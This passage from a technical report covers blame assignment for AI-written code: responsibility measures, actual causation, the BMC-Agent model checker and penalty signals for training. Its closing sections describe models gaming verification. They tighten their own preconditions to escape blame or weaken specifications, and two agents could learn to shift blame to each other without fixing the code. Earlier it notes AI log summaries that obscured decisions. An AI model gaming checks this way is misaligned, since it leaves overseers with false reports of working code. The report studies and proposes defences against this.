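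That project also stored logs of the agents' sessions, and its developers found that AI-written summaries of the logs left out or obscured important decisions. The shop should therefore keep the full conversation. A summary might say that a model "added a ten-unit discount" and omit that the model had identified the problem with cheap items but not addressed it.

These rules identify who answers for the rule in case A, but in case D the shop needs to know who approved the ban on negative results. The records should list an author and a reviewer for the agreement to ban them, separate from those of the code on either side.

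### When two components both contributed

A label names one component, but two can cause a failure together. Suppose the shop applies two discounts to an item priced at 5, first `coupon` and then `loyalty`. Different models wrote the two modules, and each has a contract requiring it to return at least 0 when it receives at least 0.

| | `coupon` takes off | `loyalty` takes off | Price without checks | Label with checks |
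|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale 1 | 4 | 3 | −2 | `loyalty` |
| Sale 2 | 10 | 8 | −13 | `coupon` |

In sale 1, `coupon` returns 1, which passes, and `loyalty` turns the 1 into −2. If the shop applied the discounts in the opposite order, the label would be `coupon`, even though the two discounts together make the price negative in either order.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure each one's contribution by counting changes. Let `k` be the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on this component alone. Its degree of responsibility is then:

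```
1 / (k + 1)     if the component is a cause of the outcome
0               if it is not
```

In sale 1, removing either discount makes the price positive, so `k` is 0 and each module has responsibility 1. In sale 2, removing `coupon` alone leaves a price of −3. The outcome depends on `coupon` only once `loyalty` is removed too, so `k` is 1 and `coupon` has responsibility 1/2. The same holds for `loyalty`. Chockler and Halpern use an election as their example. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's vote decided the result. In a 6–5 win, each of the six who voted for the winner has responsibility 1.

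The degrees are better suited to choosing repairs than to dividing up the damage. In sale 1, fixing either module would have prevented the negative price, while in sale 2 the shop has to fix both. The degrees aren't shares of the damage, since they add up to 2 in sale 1.

Chockler and Halpern define blame differently from contract systems. For them it is the responsibility that a person could have expected before acting, averaged over the situations that person thought possible. Suppose an engineer approves the coupon from sale 2 without knowing what the customer will buy or whether the loyalty discount will apply, and considers four situations equally likely:

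```
price 5,   with loyalty discount      responsibility 1/2
price 5,   coupon alone               responsibility 1
price 50,  with loyalty discount      responsibility 0
price 50,  coupon alone               responsibility 0

blame = (1/2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 3/8
```

An engineer who sincerely believed that everything in the shop cost at least 20 would have a blame of 0. A lawyer might reply that the engineer should have looked at the price list. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories consider what a person knew, should have known, or knew afterwards. This is another reason to store conversations and reviews, since they can show whether the model was given the price list.

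The numbers depend on how someone models the events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the responsibility of the one whose rock hits first is 1/2 or 1, depending on which details the model includes and which alternatives it allows. The definitions also leave out a person's intentions and the options they had, both of which matter for moral judgements.

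### Breaking a rule and causing the harm

A failed check shows that a component broke its contract, but not that the breach caused any harm. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with the film *Flight*, in which an airline pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight and the plane goes into a dive. The pilot deserves a penalty for breaking the rules, and so do the maintenance staff for not replacing a worn part, but only the staff's mistake caused the dive.

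The same can happen in the shop if its checks log failures and let the program continue. Suppose the log has two entries. In the first, `checkout` passed a price of −3 while drawing a preview that nobody used. In the second, `coupon` returned −5, and the shop paid a customer 5 to take an item. Both modules broke a contract, but only the violation by `coupon` lost the shop money.

Datta and colleagues define an actual cause by narrowing down a log of what the programs did. They find the shortest part of the log that is enough to reproduce the harm, then remove the steps that only kept the other programs running and whose results made no difference.

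Datta and colleagues' main example is a stolen password. A user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's key is genuine, accepting it if at least two agree. An attacker substitutes another key, all three notaries wrongly confirm it, and the user sends the attacker the password. Because two notaries were enough, they find three independent causes, each involving a different pair. The user and the server are part of all three. The user followed the rules exactly. The server broke them by answering an unrelated message, but everything it did that mattered to the theft followed its prescribed program. Datta and colleagues call such a component a harmless deviant and remove it from the list of suspects.

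In the shop, `charge` can be in the user's position. If no check guards the rule, `charge` passes on the −5 exactly as it was proved to do, so it is part of the cause without being at fault.

The method assumes that no harm could occur if every program satisfied its contract. The shop's contracts don't meet that condition, because a rule that returns 50 for an item priced at 5 satisfies its contract and still overcharges the customer. The formal definitions also cover only simple programs without branches or loops, although the idea is more general. Replaying the model that wrote a component is harder than replaying the component itself, because the component's code is fixed but the model can produce different code from the same prompt.

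The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers, including makers of defective components, can be liable under it for injury, damaged property and lost data even if they took reasonable care. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer the shop overcharged would need another legal basis for a claim.

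### Deciding whether the caller, the code or the contract is wrong

Once the shop has traced a failure, it still has to choose what to repair. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a system that makes a similar choice for C and Rust code that has no specifications. Language-model agents propose contracts, and a bounded model checker tests them by examining every possible run of a function up to a fixed number of steps. If a run breaks a rule, the checker returns a concrete counterexample.

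One example uses `read_u32`, a function from an operating system written largely by a language model. It reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are available.

1. An agent proposes a precondition, that the memory address must not be null.
2. The checker finds a counterexample, a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes after it.
3. The system looks at the code that calls `read_u32` and finds that no caller in the project ever passes such an address.
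4. An agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes.
5. The checker confirms that the function is now safe, and every caller has to meet the new condition.

The fault in this example was in the contract. The outcome would have been different if a caller could really have passed a short piece of memory:

| What the counterexample shows | What BMC-Agent does |
|---|---|
| A caller can produce the bad input, and the failure looks realistic | Reports a bug |
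| The failure relies on a result that another function never returns | Tightens that function's postcondition |
| No caller in the project can produce the bad input | Tightens the precondition |

To decide between these, the system first replaces simplified stand-ins for other functions with the real code and repeats the check. It then follows the bad input back through the callers, and an agent tries to write a program that triggers the failure. Finally, an agent judges whether the failure could happen in the real system.

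Tightening a precondition to exclude the input behind a counterexample always makes the counterexample disappear, so this step could easily hide bugs. A guard therefore requires each new condition to leave some inputs valid and to hold at every call the system can see. A solver checks the second requirement. In one experiment with 611 rounds of refinement, the guard rejected 95 proposed conditions.

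This guard would stop the trick described earlier, in which a model makes the discount rule provable by requiring a price of at least 10. `charge` may pass any price from 0 up, so the solver would find a call that breaks the new condition, and the system would reject the condition. But the guard can check only known callers. Outside programs can also call `read_u32` and might pass too few bytes. Whether that counts as a bug depends on what the function's authors promised.

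The system reads a function's callers as well as the function itself, which would be its best chance in case D. If the shop already had code that pays refunds, an agent might infer that a negative price has a meaning.

### What BMC-Agent found

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions from the same AI-written operating system. It reported 43 possible bugs, and people who read the source code confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a model checker, reported 120, of which 20 were confirmed. The two tools' findings overlapped little. FM-Agent found six cases in which a function broke its documented contract or did things in the wrong order, while BMC-Agent found none. The BMC-Agent run took about 14 hours and cost an estimated 15 cents per function.

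On 29 Linux driver programs with known errors, BMC-Agent reached 18 of the errors, while the same model checker alone reached 10. On a simpler set of programs, the agents did not change the results. In real software, BMC-Agent found 68 confirmed defects in eleven projects besides Linux. Sun and colleagues also sent 42 fixes to Linux developers, who had accepted 14 into the main version by 23 November 2026. These acceptances are the best evidence that the findings were useful, because the maintainers judged the fixes independently.

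Sun and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using 47 functions in which the full version had found 11 confirmed bugs. Without the final step, which judges whether a failure is realistic, the system found only one, partly because that step also triggers contract repair. But the 11 bugs came from the full system's own results, so no other version could score higher.

A clean result from BMC-Agent is weaker than a proof because it covers runs only up to the chosen limit and depends on contracts that agents inferred. By this report's definition, such code is unverified, although it is much better tested than most.

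### Verifier feedback in repair and training

BMC-Agent uses counterexamples as feedback for repairing contracts. People wrote and revised the Linux patches, so we can't conclude from the study that agents can repair code from counterexamples alone. The agent did make smaller repairs to test programs. The system used fixed rules to generate a test program for each of the 600 functions, and 546 compiled on the first try. The agent rebuilt 53 of the other 54.

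*TraceCoder* (2026) includes repair in the authorship record. Its agent writes code, runs tests and tries again, recording which failures shaped each line of the final program. A programmer who wonders why the discount rule contains an odd condition could look up the failed test behind it. Lines that were right the first time may have no such history, even if they are the most important.

The kernel's rules for AI assistants require a similar loop of reproducing the bug, writing a fix, and checking that the fix works. The documentation also recommends fixing a bug in the session where the model found it, because the model still has its reasoning available, but it gives no measurements to support this.

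Verifier feedback can also train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that earn a high reward, which can include the verifier's verdict. Research on this approach has so far focused mostly on stopping models from weakening the specification. The work on provably correct code, for example, compares each finished specification with the original. The verdict covers a whole submission, so if several components fail together, it doesn't show which of them should be penalised.

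### Aiming the penalty

A blame label could supply that information. Nobody appears to have trained a coding model this way, so the following is a proposal. Suppose two models wrote `coupon` and `loyalty`, and training subtracts a point for a failure:

| Signal | Sale 1: `coupon` | Sale 1: `loyalty` | Sale 2: `coupon` | Sale 2: `loyalty` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole program failed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
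| Blame label | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The whole-program signal would also take a point from the author of `charge`, even though `charge` did nothing wrong. The label avoids that, but it misses one of the two faulty discounts in each sale. This should even out over many sales, because `coupon` in sale 1 also breaks its contract by itself whenever the price is below 4. The degree of responsibility covers both components, but computing it requires rerunning the program with parts removed and deciding what counts as removing them.

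A label is a useful training signal only if the contract is right. In case D, training would penalize the model that wrote a correct refund rule, and repeated penalties would teach it not to allow refunds. A person tracing a single failure can notice that the contract is wrong, but a training process that handles millions of failures would apply the penalty anyway.

Blame-based penalties also give a model a stronger reason to change the contract. Under a whole-program penalty, shifting the blame to another component doesn't help the model, because the program still fails. Under a blame-based penalty, the model could escape by tightening its own precondition so that the caller is blamed next time, which may be easier than writing a better rule. Two agents trained together could learn to pass the blame back and forth without either fixing the code.

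Some defences against this already exist. In Philipp's project, agents may not edit approved specifications and must report conflicts instead. BMC-Agent's guard rejects a tighter precondition if a known caller would break it. Combining these defences with blame-based penalties would be new and would need two further rules. The training system should base penalties on the contract as it stood before the model's attempt, and it should withhold them while someone investigates a reported conflict. In case D, the model could then report that the ban on negative results rules out refunds, without losing points while the shop decided.
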